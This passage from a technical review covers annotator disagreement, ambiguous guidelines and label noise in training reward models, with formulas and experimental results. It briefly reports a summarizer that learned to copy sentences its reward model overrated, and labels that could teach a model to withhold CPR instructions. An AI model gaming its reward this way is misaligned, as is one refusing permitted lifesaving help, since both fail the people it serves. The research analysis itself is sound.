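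Claude flagged 48% of the answers as non-compliant or unclear, and o3 flagged about 36%. That difference in strictness alone would make them disagree on about 13% of answers, but they disagreed on 32%. Zhang and colleagues also found that no model was stricter in every context.

In one disputed case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. The chatbot supplied a detailed list of other topics. o3 rated the response as complying with the rules because nothing in the list was false, while Claude rated it as breaking them because leaving out two well-established theories conflicts with the requirement to be factually accurate. OpenAI could settle whether an omission can be inaccurate by adding one sentence to the document, but it would first have to decide how far a chatbot should go along with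 a parent's beliefs.

Agreement on everyday questions is probably higher than the kappa of 0.42 suggests, because Zhang and colleagues generated prompts that force a choice between two values. The figure also comes from 2025 models and a 2025 version of the document.

Much shorter rules cause disagreement too. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five openly available models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. Unanimity is a demanding measure of consensus, because if each model independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the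 time, at least one would dissent in about half the conversations.

A list of rules also leaves open how to combine them. If two rules favour answer A and one favours answer B, an annotator could go with the majority or follow the most important rule. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tests this by holding the rules fixed and changing the procedure for choosing an answer. The procedures include taking a majority vote, following the most accurate applicable rule and giving the whole list to a language model. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, report that the procedures agreed only 73% of the time. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* interprets such disagreement as a gap in the rules rather than an error by any procedure. That is reasonable if the rules don't set priorities,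 but a procedure can also apply a clear list badly.

### Measuring how ambiguous a rule is

Dong and colleagues measure a rule's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to particular cases. Each person says whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Permitting counts as 1, prohibiting as 0, and neither as one half. If the average is *s*, the disagreement score for that case is

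4 × s × (1 − s)

When 27 of 30 people say that a rule permits something and three say that the rule prohibits it, *s* is 0.9 and the score is 0.36. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when people split evenly, and also when all 30 say that the rule does neither. Dong and colleagues count the second case as ambiguity because the rule doesn't settle what to do, even though the people agree with one another. The rule's overall score is the average over all cases.

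They tested the measure with 20 campus speech policies, which they wrote to range from platitudes to precise legal tests, and 20 cases based on real controversies. For each policy, 30 American adults, split evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged every case. Language models playing invented stakeholders then judged the same policies. The two sets of ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48. With only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.75, so simulated people are not yet a safe substitute for real ones.

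Asking a model to judge a policy's ambiguity worked less well, probably because the model responded to vague-sounding language. People can disagree about how to apply a policy even when its wording sounds decisive. To find out whether guidelines are clear, a supervisor should therefore have annotators label difficult cases rather than ask them whether the guidelines seem clear.

The score depends on the annotators as well as the text. Someone who dislikes a speaker may read a policy as prohibiting the speech when the speaker's supporters do not. Rewriting the policy may not remove that disagreement if their real dispute is over whether the speech should be allowed.

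### When a clearer rule gives worse labels

He and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement on the five rules that had divided their models most. They took 12 strategies used to interpret laws and told all five models to use the same one. One strategy keeps to the literal text, while another reads a rule broadly in light of its purpose. Disagreement was usually lower with a shared strategy than without one, though for some rules only a few strategies helped.

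The literal and broad strategies sometimes lead to opposite labels for the same conversation. The models may all label an answer as compliant when they apply a rule literally and as noncompliant when they apply it broadly. Both sets of labels could have perfect agreement, so the supervisor would have to choose a strategy on other grounds.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, and report that this made judgements significantly more consistent. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one and about 0.97 when they split three to two. Their general formula minimises worst-case disagreement plus a penalty for undesirable features such as long text or large changes from the original. The formula does not measure whether the new rule gives the verdicts its writer wanted. For example,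 a rule that an answer must contain the words "for humanity's benefit" would be easy to apply consistently but nearly useless. The penalty for large changes makes such a rewrite less likely, but a small edit can also resolve an ambiguity the wrong way.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) discuss a rule from OpenAI's Model Spec that a refusal should typically be a single sentence with a brief apology. They found this rule easy to evaluate. In their example, all the model annotators agreed that a short refusal from GPT-4.1 complied and that longer ones from Claude and Gemini did not. OpenAI had to choose between short refusals and ones that explain more, and an equally clear rule that encouraged explanations could have produced the opposite labels.

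The other rule told chatbots to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. When chatbots explained how to perform CPR, the annotators marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think that the annotators followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. They did not ask the people who wrote the rule, but a rule against imminent harm was very unlikely to be meant to reduce help for a person whose heart had stopped. Training a model on those labels could teach it to withhold CPR instructions.

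Such cases are a reason to leave some rules open. Dong and colleagues note that a flexible rule can adapt to circumstances its writers did not foresee, and that vague wording may help people with different views reach a compromise. But in public consultations from Taiwan and Austria, they found that ambiguous proposals did not attract broader support across opposing groups. In a British experiment on political statements, ambiguity was associated with less strong agreement and hardly any change in opposition. However, the ambiguity scores in both analyses came from simulated people.

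Flexibility also has a drawback in annotation, because somebody still has to choose a label for each item. If the guidelines leave the choice open, each annotator makes it, and the supervisor may never learn how. She can instead collect the cases on which annotators disagree, label them herself and check that any rewritten rule leads to the same labels, including on new cases that she has also labeled. Pradhan and colleagues' annotators did much of the searching for such cases, but only the supervisor could settle questions such as whether a wolf counted as a dog.

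## Mathematical theory and experiments with artificial label errors

Clearer guidelines reduce wrong labels but don't eliminate them, so a supervisor also needs to know how the remaining errors affect a trained model. Simple algebra gives part of the answer. Researchers have also tested this by changing a known share of labels they treat as correct and training models on the result.

### Random flips

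Suppose annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and random slips then reverse a share e of their choices. A recorded vote for A is either a preference for A that survived or a preference for B that a slip reversed:

observed preference for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Take p = 0.90 and e = 0.17, which is the error rate that the earlier formula gives for independent annotators who agree on 72% of pairs. The observed preference is 0.17 + 0.66 × 0.90, or about 0.76. A reward model trained on these labels learns a smaller gap between the two scores, 1.2 points instead of 2.2, but A still scores higher. Subtracting one half from both sides shows why:

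observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random flips move every preference closer to an even split, but the preferred option stays the same as long as the flip rate e is below one half. Liu and Tao (2014) prove a general version of this result in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*. With enough data, a suitable training method can still find the best classifier when labels are flipped independently at a rate below 50%.

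The model can still rank two answers in the wrong order if annotators never compare them directly. With 17% of labels flipped, an answer can be expected to win at most 83% of its recorded comparisons, so a direct comparison can produce a gap of at most 1.6 points. Suppose A's true score is 10 points above C's, while B is 4 points above D, and D is 4 points above C. The model learns a gap of 1.6 points between A and C, but 1.5 between B and D and another 1.5 between D and C, which puts B 3.0 points above C. It therefore ranks B above A, although A's true score is two points higher. A training method that accounts for the flips avoids this mistake.

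### The price in data

When 17% of labels are randomly flipped, the observed preference share is expected to be only 66% as far from one half as it would be without flips, which makes the preference harder to distinguish from chance. Because chance variation in the share falls with the square root of the number of labels, detecting the preference equally reliably takes about 1/0.66², or 2.3, times as many labels. For a flip rate e, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 2e)².

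| Share of labels flipped | Observed preference when p = 0.90 | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 17% | 0.76 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25 |
| 45% | 0.54 | 100 |

The multiplier is consistent with a result for two-label classifiers that Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). When both labels flip at the same rate e, the main term in their upper bound on a model's extra error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e). For many kinds of model, that term also shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many items. But the multiplier is too low for clear preferences. When p is 0.90, flips at 17% raise the number of labels needed by a factor of about 4.6, because the votes would vary so little without the flips.

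Natarajan and colleagues also flipped labels in real and artificial datasets. A standard classifier was right 90.8% of the time on artificial two-dimensional points with no labels flipped, and 88.5% with 40% flipped. On data from 270 heart patients, their own method was right 83.0% of the time with 20% of labels flipped and 57.0% with 40% flipped. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 55.6% of the time. According to the table, 270 labels with 40% flipped are equivalent to about 11 correct ones.

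Random errors may also affect one label more than the other. Suppose annotators miss 30% of unsafe answers but never call a safe answer unsafe. If an answer has a 60% chance of being unsafe by the supervisor's standard, annotators will label it unsafe only 42% of the time, and a model that predicts the more likely label will call it safe. Natarajan and colleagues show that moving the model's threshold corrects this. In this example, the model should flag an answer when the predicted probability of an "unsafe" label exceeds 35% rather than 50%.

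### Annotators who follow another rule

Now suppose that annotators reverse the supervisor's preference on one class of items, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is better. On those pairs, the supervisor prefers the shorter answer with probability 0.90 and the annotators with probability 0.10. The share of reversed labels within the class is 1, so the formula gives 1 − p, and the reward model learns a gap of 2.2 points in favour of the longer answer.

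Collecting more labels makes this worse. For one of these pairs, a single label is wrong 90% of the time, the majority of three labels 97%, and the majority of five 99%. Adding more pairs of the same kind only makes the model more confident that longer answers are better. If some annotators follow the supervisor and others follow the length rule, the preference reverses once more than half follow the length rule.

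An overall error rate does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Suppose annotators reverse 17% of the supervisor's choices. If the reversals are random, a model with enough data can still learn the right order for every pair, but if annotators reverse every pair of one kind, the model will rank those 17% wrongly however much data it gets. The share of such pairs can then grow when a language model is trained on the reward model's scores, because the language model produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. OpenAI's 2019 summarizer did this when it learned to copy sentences.

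A model can learn a rule only if it can detect what the rule depends on. If annotators favour answers with correct-looking citations and the model cannot recognise a citation, their errors are effectively random for that model. A more capable model may learn the annotators' preference, so labels that did little harm to an earlier model could cause errors in a later one.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors favouring one side of a comparison are equivalent to evenly spread random flips. The proof relies on the fact that swapping the two answers also swaps the label. The paper's example of one-sided error is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's. But the equivalence holds only if errors don't depend on what is in the pair, and this annotator's do. If the older model's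 answer is better in 40% of pairs, she mislabels exactly those pairs. Her labels would be the same whichever answer was better, so no training method could recover the supervisor's preferences from them. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge more generally that real errors often depend on the item.

### Equal agreement, different damage

*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used a simulation to show that label errors can be harmless or harmful at the same kappa. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five labels, so they knew every correct label. They then simulated annotators who either made random mistakes or overused the rarest label.

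Reidsma and Carletta trained a small neural network on 2,000 items with corrupted labels. They tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and once against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of corruption, with kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of relationship between the feature and the label.

When the annotators' mistakes were random, the network learned the real pattern even at very low kappas, but its measured accuracy was too low because correct predictions were scored as errors wherever the test label was wrong. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its predictions therefore matched some of the annotators' mistakes, and once kappa fell far enough, this made its measured accuracy higher than its true accuracy.

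The kappa below which measured accuracy was too high depended on how well the feature predicted the label. When the relationship was very strong, the problem appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, the problem appeared at kappas between 0.67 and 0.80, which researchers commonly tolerate. When it was weak, the problem could appear above 0.80. In a project with a kappa of 0.70, a model with a good test score could therefore be more or less accurate than that score.

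Kappa could be worse at detecting errors by real annotators than by simulated ones. The simulated annotators must have overused the label on different items, since kappa fell as they overused it more. Real annotators who apply the same wrong rule to the same items would have a high kappa, and a model trained on their labels would still learn the error.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking only at the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If one annotator often labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other doesn't, that pair of labels will be unusually common among the disagreements. Two annotators who disagree cannot have chosen the same label, so their labels will be somewhat associated even if their errors are random, and the test has to allow for this. The test doesn't work when there are only two possible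 labels, because each annotator's label then determines the other's whenever they disagree. In that case, the supervisor has to sort the labels by suspected features instead, as described earlier.

### More items or more labels per item

If errors are random, a supervisor can reduce their effect by labeling more items or by collecting more labels for each one. Suppose she can afford 30,000 labels with an error rate of 17%. By the multiplier above, labeling 30,000 pairs once each is worth about 13,100 correct labels. Labeling 10,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority label cuts the error rate to about 8%, but is worth only about 7,200 correct labels.

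If new pairs are free, labeling more pairs once is better than labeling the same pairs repeatedly. Collecting three labels per pair becomes better once a pair costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a label, or about as much as one label when the error rate is 30%. This favours single labels for chatbot answers, which are cheap to generate, and several labels each for medical scans, which are expensive.

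Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied this choice by adding random errors to 12 datasets and training decision trees on them. Repeated labeling sometimes worked better even when new items were free. The simple multiplier does not predict this because it treats each new item as equally useful, whereas a model already trained on many items may gain less from another item than from cleaner labels. When items had a cost, even labeling every item several times gave a considerable advantage. Choosing uncertain items for extra labels generally worked better still.

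Extra labels don't always help. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority label is right 78.8% of the time, so the supervisor would do slightly better to use the best annotator alone. Sheng and colleagues also point out that when annotators are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority label worse. With three annotators who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time. Annotators can be right less than half the time on one class of items even if they are usually right overall.

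A supervisor who has several labels per item must also decide whether to combine them before training. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on every label with training on majority labels. In its basic model, all annotators share one rule for separating the two labels and err at random more often on items close to the dividing line. With nine labels per item instead of one, training on all of them divides the variance of the estimated rule by nine, while training on majority labels divides it by only about three, the square root of nine.

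Majority labels lose information about how evenly annotators split on each item. Nine annotators give a clear item the same majority label almost every time, so only items near the boundary between labels provide much information about exactly where it lies. Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If 60% of annotators prefer an answer, it wins a vote of nine about 73% of the time, and a model trained on the votes learns 73% instead of 60%.

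Majority voting does better than training on all labels when the model is based on wrong assumptions about how annotators err. In that case, Cheng and colleagues find that collecting more labels per item eventually stops reducing the error if the model is trained on all of them, while majority labels keep slowly improving the estimate. They still assume that annotators share the correct dividing line, and if annotators share a wrong one, both methods will learn it.

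### Losses that tolerate flips

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a penalty for predictions that don't fit the labels. The usual loss for preference comparisons is logistic, and it grows without limit as the model's score for the answer labeled worse rises above its score for the answer labeled better. If a model scores A five points above B, a correct label adds 0.007 to the loss and a flipped one adds 5.0. A few flipped labels on clear-cut pairs can therefore have a large effect on the model.

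Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss for the known rate of flips. When both labels flip equally often, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × loss for the recorded label − e × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss that the correct labels would have given. But a supervisor rarely knows e. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) notes that most methods for noisy labels need the error rates, or extra labels to estimate them. Liu and Tao get an upper limit on the error rate from the clearest items. If only 17% of recorded votes go against the favourite on the most one-sided pairs, the rate of random flips cannot be higher than 17%.

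Other researchers have looked for losses that tolerate flips without any estimate of e. Such losses were already known for tasks with two labels when Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) set out sufficient conditions for a loss to be noise-tolerant, with deep networks in mind. Nishimori and colleagues apply the idea to preferences with losses for which the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. One example is the sigmoid loss, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. A flipped label can never add more than 1 to it, and random flips change its average in a familiar way:

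average loss on flipped labels = e + (1 − 2e) × average loss on correct labels

With the sigmoid loss, the same model minimises the expected loss with or without random label flips. However, the loss can recover only which answer is better, not by how much. It also doesn't protect against errors that annotators make by following a shared rule. On pairs where they always reverse the supervisor's preference, the flip rate e is 1, and minimising the loss leads the model to prefer the wrong answer.

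### Flipping preference labels on purpose

Two experiments randomly flipped some of the preference labels used to train language models. Both used direct preference optimization, which trains directly on preference pairs, but their results look very different.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model that was small even then, on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. A larger reward model served as the supervisor and supplied the correct label for each pair of answers. The researchers corrupted some of these labels, then used the same reward model to judge whether the trained model's answers were better than those of the model it started from.

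Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50%, but was slightly harmful when the labels were completely random. This pattern fits the table of multipliers, in which moving from 40% to 45% flips quadruples the number of labels needed.

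Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. GPT-4o mini judged whether the model's answers were more helpful than reference answers. The table shows the win rates for three of the losses they compared.

| Loss | Anthropic data, no added flips | Anthropic data, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
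|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected, given the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With the standard loss, performance fell by only about five points when 40% of the labels were flipped. The corrected loss did no better, even with the true flip rate, perhaps because correcting an average cannot replace lost information. The sigmoid loss did better on both datasets, even without added flips. Errors already present in the original labels could explain this, and there probably were some, but the sigmoid loss may simply suit this kind of training.

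The models were compared against different opponents, which could explain much of the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results. Gao and colleagues compared the trained model with its own starting point, so a 50% win rate means that preference training brought no improvement. Nishimori and colleagues compared the model with fixed reference answers, which the starting model may often have beaten already. If it won 75% of the time before preference training, the fall from 84.5% to 79.6% would have erased about half the gain.

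The starting models also differed. The Llama model could already follow instructions, and it was trained to imitate the preferred answers before it was trained on pairs. If the imitation step used the unflipped labels, it preserved information that the flips later removed. The choice of judge may also matter. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to supply the labels and to judge the results, so its scores would reflect any failure to learn the labels, whereas GPT-4o mini's judgments were based on a separate standard of helpfulness.

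The small loss is more surprising because Nishimori and colleagues added flips to existing labels, whereas Gao and colleagues started with labels that were correct by definition. If a quarter of the existing labels were already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels would leave 45% wrong, and Gao and colleagues' results deteriorated quickly at that level.

The standard loss is sometimes less robust. Nishimori and colleagues also trained a small network to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. When 40% of the labels were flipped, its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. This network trained on its 10,000 pairs 100 times, enough to start memorising flipped labels, whereas the language model saw each pair once in preference training.

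### Artificial flips and real annotators

Besides uniform flips, Gao and colleagues tested noise that made errors more likely when two answers had similar scores, and noise that added random error to each answer's score. All three types did similar harm at the same error rate, so they conclude that the rate of noise matters rather than its type. But all three were random and did not favour long answers, confident answers or any other recognisable kind. The comparison therefore cannot show that systematic divergence is equally harmless at a low rate.

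Removing pairs with similar scores did not help against uniform flips, which are as common on clear pairs as on close ones. It did improve results under the other two kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data. However, the filter used scores from the reward model that had supplied the correct labels. A supervisor with such scores could correct the labels instead, and real filters have much poorer information.

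Real label errors are concentrated on certain items. Chew and colleagues found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that differed from the consensus. They note that researchers studying noisy labels often assume random flips because the causes of real errors are poorly understood. This assumption matters even when the average error rate is right. For example, an average of 17% could mean 6% on four fifths of the items and 61% on the rest. With enough data, a model would then learn the right order on the first group and the wrong order on the second, whereas uniform flips at 17% would not reverse the order on either.

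A low error rate after training on randomly flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well when trained on a dataset with the same rate of real disagreement. A more relevant test would reverse labels according to a rule that annotators might follow, such as always choosing the longer answer, and compare the result with that of the same number of random flips. For complicated cases, Reidsma and Carletta similarly recommend simulating the kind and amount of disagreement that researchers suspect in their own data.

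## Training experiments that remove or keep disputed examples

Researchers train models on the same dataset with and without the disputed items to measure the effects of real disagreement, which artificially flipped labels do not show. In OpenAI's 2020 summary project, removing doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate, but cleaning the data helped a lot in some later projects. Much of the difference depends on whether the disputed labels were wrong or the items were only hard to judge.

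### Four sets of summary comparisons

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) reused the comparisons from that project, which included some pairs judged by many annotators. All 22 votes on a post about dating a married man went to one summary, while the votes on a post about a road trip split 11 to 11 between two summaries that asked almost the same question in different words. They argue that agreement depends heavily on how much two summaries differ in quality.

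One experiment used four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mix of agreement levels like that of the full dataset, and a random sample. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was trained on each set and tested on 1,267 other comparisons drawn at random. The model trained on the low-agreement set learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. The one trained on the mixed set learned fastest and was the most accurate.

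They then checked how well each model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
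| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that the level of agreement affects which aspects of quality a model learns, since the high-agreement set was better for consistency and the mixed set for coherence. The results for the random set, in the last row, make this doubtful. They acknowledge that the random set was similar in composition to the mixed one, yet the two differ by 0.34 on consistency, almost as much as the high-agreement and mixed sets do (0.40). Chance differences between samples or training runs could therefore explain much of the pattern. The random set also had the highest average over the four qualities, at 0.63, while the high-agreement and mixed sets tied at 0.57.

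The poor result for the low-agreement set is more convincing, and not surprising. When 11 people prefer each summary, a label that calls one better is effectively random. Because all four sets were the same size, each disputed pair took the place of a clearer one. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns less from 2,000 disputed pairs than from 2,000 clear ones, but it does not show that a project should discard disputed pairs it has already paid for.

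Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarizer. Summaries scored highest with the mixed set and lowest with the low-agreement set, while the high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three scores. No people judged these summaries, and all three scores were versions of ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. In the researchers' comparison, the correlations between ROUGE scores and experts' ratings of coherence were only 0.07 to 0.25, lower than those for three of the four reward models.

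### Three annotators per pair at Meta

Meta ran a similar experiment on a commercial product, the chat characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two replies in conversations sampled from user traffic. The researchers then made three training sets from the same labels:

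- only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed
- every label for every pair, including labels that contradict each other
- every pair once, with the label of one annotator picked at random.

They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each reply separately, and a pairwise model reads both replies together and picks one. They tested each model against unanimous labels and against one randomly chosen label per pair. The baseline was a model not trained on any of these labels.

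| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test, changing the training set moved scores by at most 0.8 points for the pairwise models and 0.4 points for the pointwise models. Nie and colleagues do not report the number of pairs or margins of error for this experiment. If the test had 2,000 pairs, each score would have a margin of error of about two points, which is too large to rank the three training sets reliably.

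The unanimous set had fewer pairs than the others but gave the same accuracy, so each of its pairs was probably more useful for training. But Meta needed three labels per pair to identify the unanimous pairs. The set with one random label per pair gave the same accuracy with a third of the labeling work.

Nie and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to tasks that require factual precision, because what people find engaging is subjective. Elsewhere in the same project, annotators judged whether a character should send a picture at a given point in a conversation, and there the researchers kept only the labels on which reviewers largely agreed. They don't report testing whether this filtering helped.

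They also filtered out some comparisons based on how much the two replies differed in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward those features. This kind of filter can catch a rule that all the annotators share, which a filter based on disagreement would miss.

The experiment covers only reward models, not chatbots trained on each set of labels. Good reward-model scores do not guarantee a better chatbot. In one of Meta's releases, the reward model for user traffic scored the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, but a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

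### Disputed labels in the test set

Disputed labels were far more harmful in Meta's test data than in its training data. Training raised the pairwise models' accuracy by five to six points on the unanimous test, but by only 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single-label test. The pointwise models gained about four points on the unanimous test and at most 1.2 on the single-label test. A team that tested only on single labels might have concluded that the training had failed.

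A rough calculation comes close to Meta's figures. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs, and a model matches a randomly chosen label 50% of the time on the rest. A model that scores 67.1% on unanimous pairs will then score about 58.6% overall, and one that scores 72.5% will score about 61.3%. The overall gain is half as large because neither model does better than chance on the disputed half, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test pairs.

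Testing against single labels also lowers the highest possible score. When two out of three annotators prefer a reply, a model that picks the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen annotator only two thirds of the time. If half the pairs split this way and annotators agree on the rest, a model that always sided with the majority would score 83%. Single labels do less harm in training, because random errors partly cancel out over many labels.

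Unanimous labels, which Nie and colleagues call a stable ground truth, are more stable than disputed ones, but a test set of only unanimous pairs measures accuracy on the easier half of the task. Three annotators guessing at random would also be unanimous on a quarter of pairs.

Benchmark developers also often remove disputed examples. *Omni-Reward* removed 23% of its test items because the written criteria for judging them were invalid, then removed 15% for conflicting preferences. A high score on the remaining items does not show how a model behaves when people disagree about how to apply a criterion.

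*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers systems that analyze images of the eye, examined 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy. One person had labeled 17% of them, two people 26%, and three or more 25%. The studies did not specify the number for the rest. Some studies with a single grader sent an image to adjudication only when the grader and the AI system disagreed. This can raise the system's measured accuracy but never lower it, because the adjudicator may side with the system, but nobody checks the images on which the system and the grader made the same mistake.

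### Cleaner data and better scores

*HelpSteer2* left about half of the individual annotations out of its dataset. Three annotators first scored each answer, and two more joined if their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. The developers kept the three closest scores, then dropped the roughly 10% of samples that still had a gap of more than two points. The annotation company also removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after the guidelines and checks improved, and to 0.791 after the last filter. Part of such a rise is automatic when a project discards labels that disagree.

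A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a common test for reward models, when trained on the filtered dataset, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. But the filtered dataset also had different prompts, better answers and clearer guidelines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. When another team trained reward models on preference pairs from the two datasets, the gap on RewardBench was about five points (83.7% against 78.8%).

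*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that cleaning can help. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, nearly all labeled by models. In an early trial, adding 12 million of these pairs unchecked to a small starting set did not improve the reward model. Filtering the pairs with language models alone raised the average score across several benchmarks by 0.1 points, while filtering by human annotators raised it by 2.3.

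The researchers also had the same human annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of guidance, then added each set to the starting data.

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and a guideline written for that pair | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines and language models | 74.2 |

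The protocol required annotators to look up factual claims and to have a model run any code. Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from unaided labels may be chance, but the gain of 3.2 from aided labels is too large for that. Annotators therefore needed to know what counted as better and have the means to check it. The experiment does not show how much each tool contributed, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the unaided annotators disagreed with one another more than the aided ones did.

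The discarded pairs were also useful once their labels were reversed. After eight rounds of labeling, the average score was 72.2 with the original data, 79.0 with the filtered data, and 83.0 when the researchers put discarded pairs back with reversed labels. In a sample from a later, automatic stage of filtering, people agreed with 92% of the reversals. Most of the discarded pairs had been labeled wrong. If they had been close to ties, people would have split over them and reversing the labels would have brought little benefit.

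This is weaker evidence about pairs that are hard to judge, because annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and threw out any they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded pairs may have been correct or useful, and that their procedure may not capture minority preferences. They also report that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early trials, the reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. When opposite preferences cancel out, a superficial feature may be the only consistent pattern left. They give no figures for these trials and describe the finding as under-studied.

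How useful a dataset appears also depends on the test. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on about 40 public datasets, including 100,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The model trained on those votes was the best at predicting other votes from the site (69.4%), but it averaged 61.7 over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the model trained on the best dataset. It did badly on a benchmark that checks whether a reward model can ignore style. The votes are therefore more useful to a developer who wants to predict what visitors like than to one who wants correct answers regardless of style.

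Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a reward model to check five public preference datasets. In four of them, its scores matched the recorded preference on only 70% to 80% of pairs. They then assembled a new dataset from all five, selecting for well-written prompts, useful kinds of task and labels that matched the reward model's scores. They found that no single criterion was enough. The new dataset was 30% smaller than the best of the originals and gave better results on key benchmarks. The gain therefore cannot be credited to removing wrong labels alone, and the reward model must have been wrong about some pairs.

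### Expert adjudication of retinal images

A medical imaging study comes closer to testing labels that the supervisor would endorse. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause loss of vision. Grading it requires spotting tiny features such as microaneurysms, and doctors often give the same image different grades. The researchers had retinal specialists discuss disputed images until they all agreed, and treated the agreed grade as correct.

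Review Education Group's *Clinical Acumen Boosts AI Accuracy* reports that a small set of adjudicated images helped raise a model's AUC for moderate or worse disease from 0.934 to 0.986. AUC is the probability that a model scores a diseased image higher than a healthy one, so the model went from ranking 6.6% of such pairs wrongly to 1.4%. It performed about as well as individual specialists.

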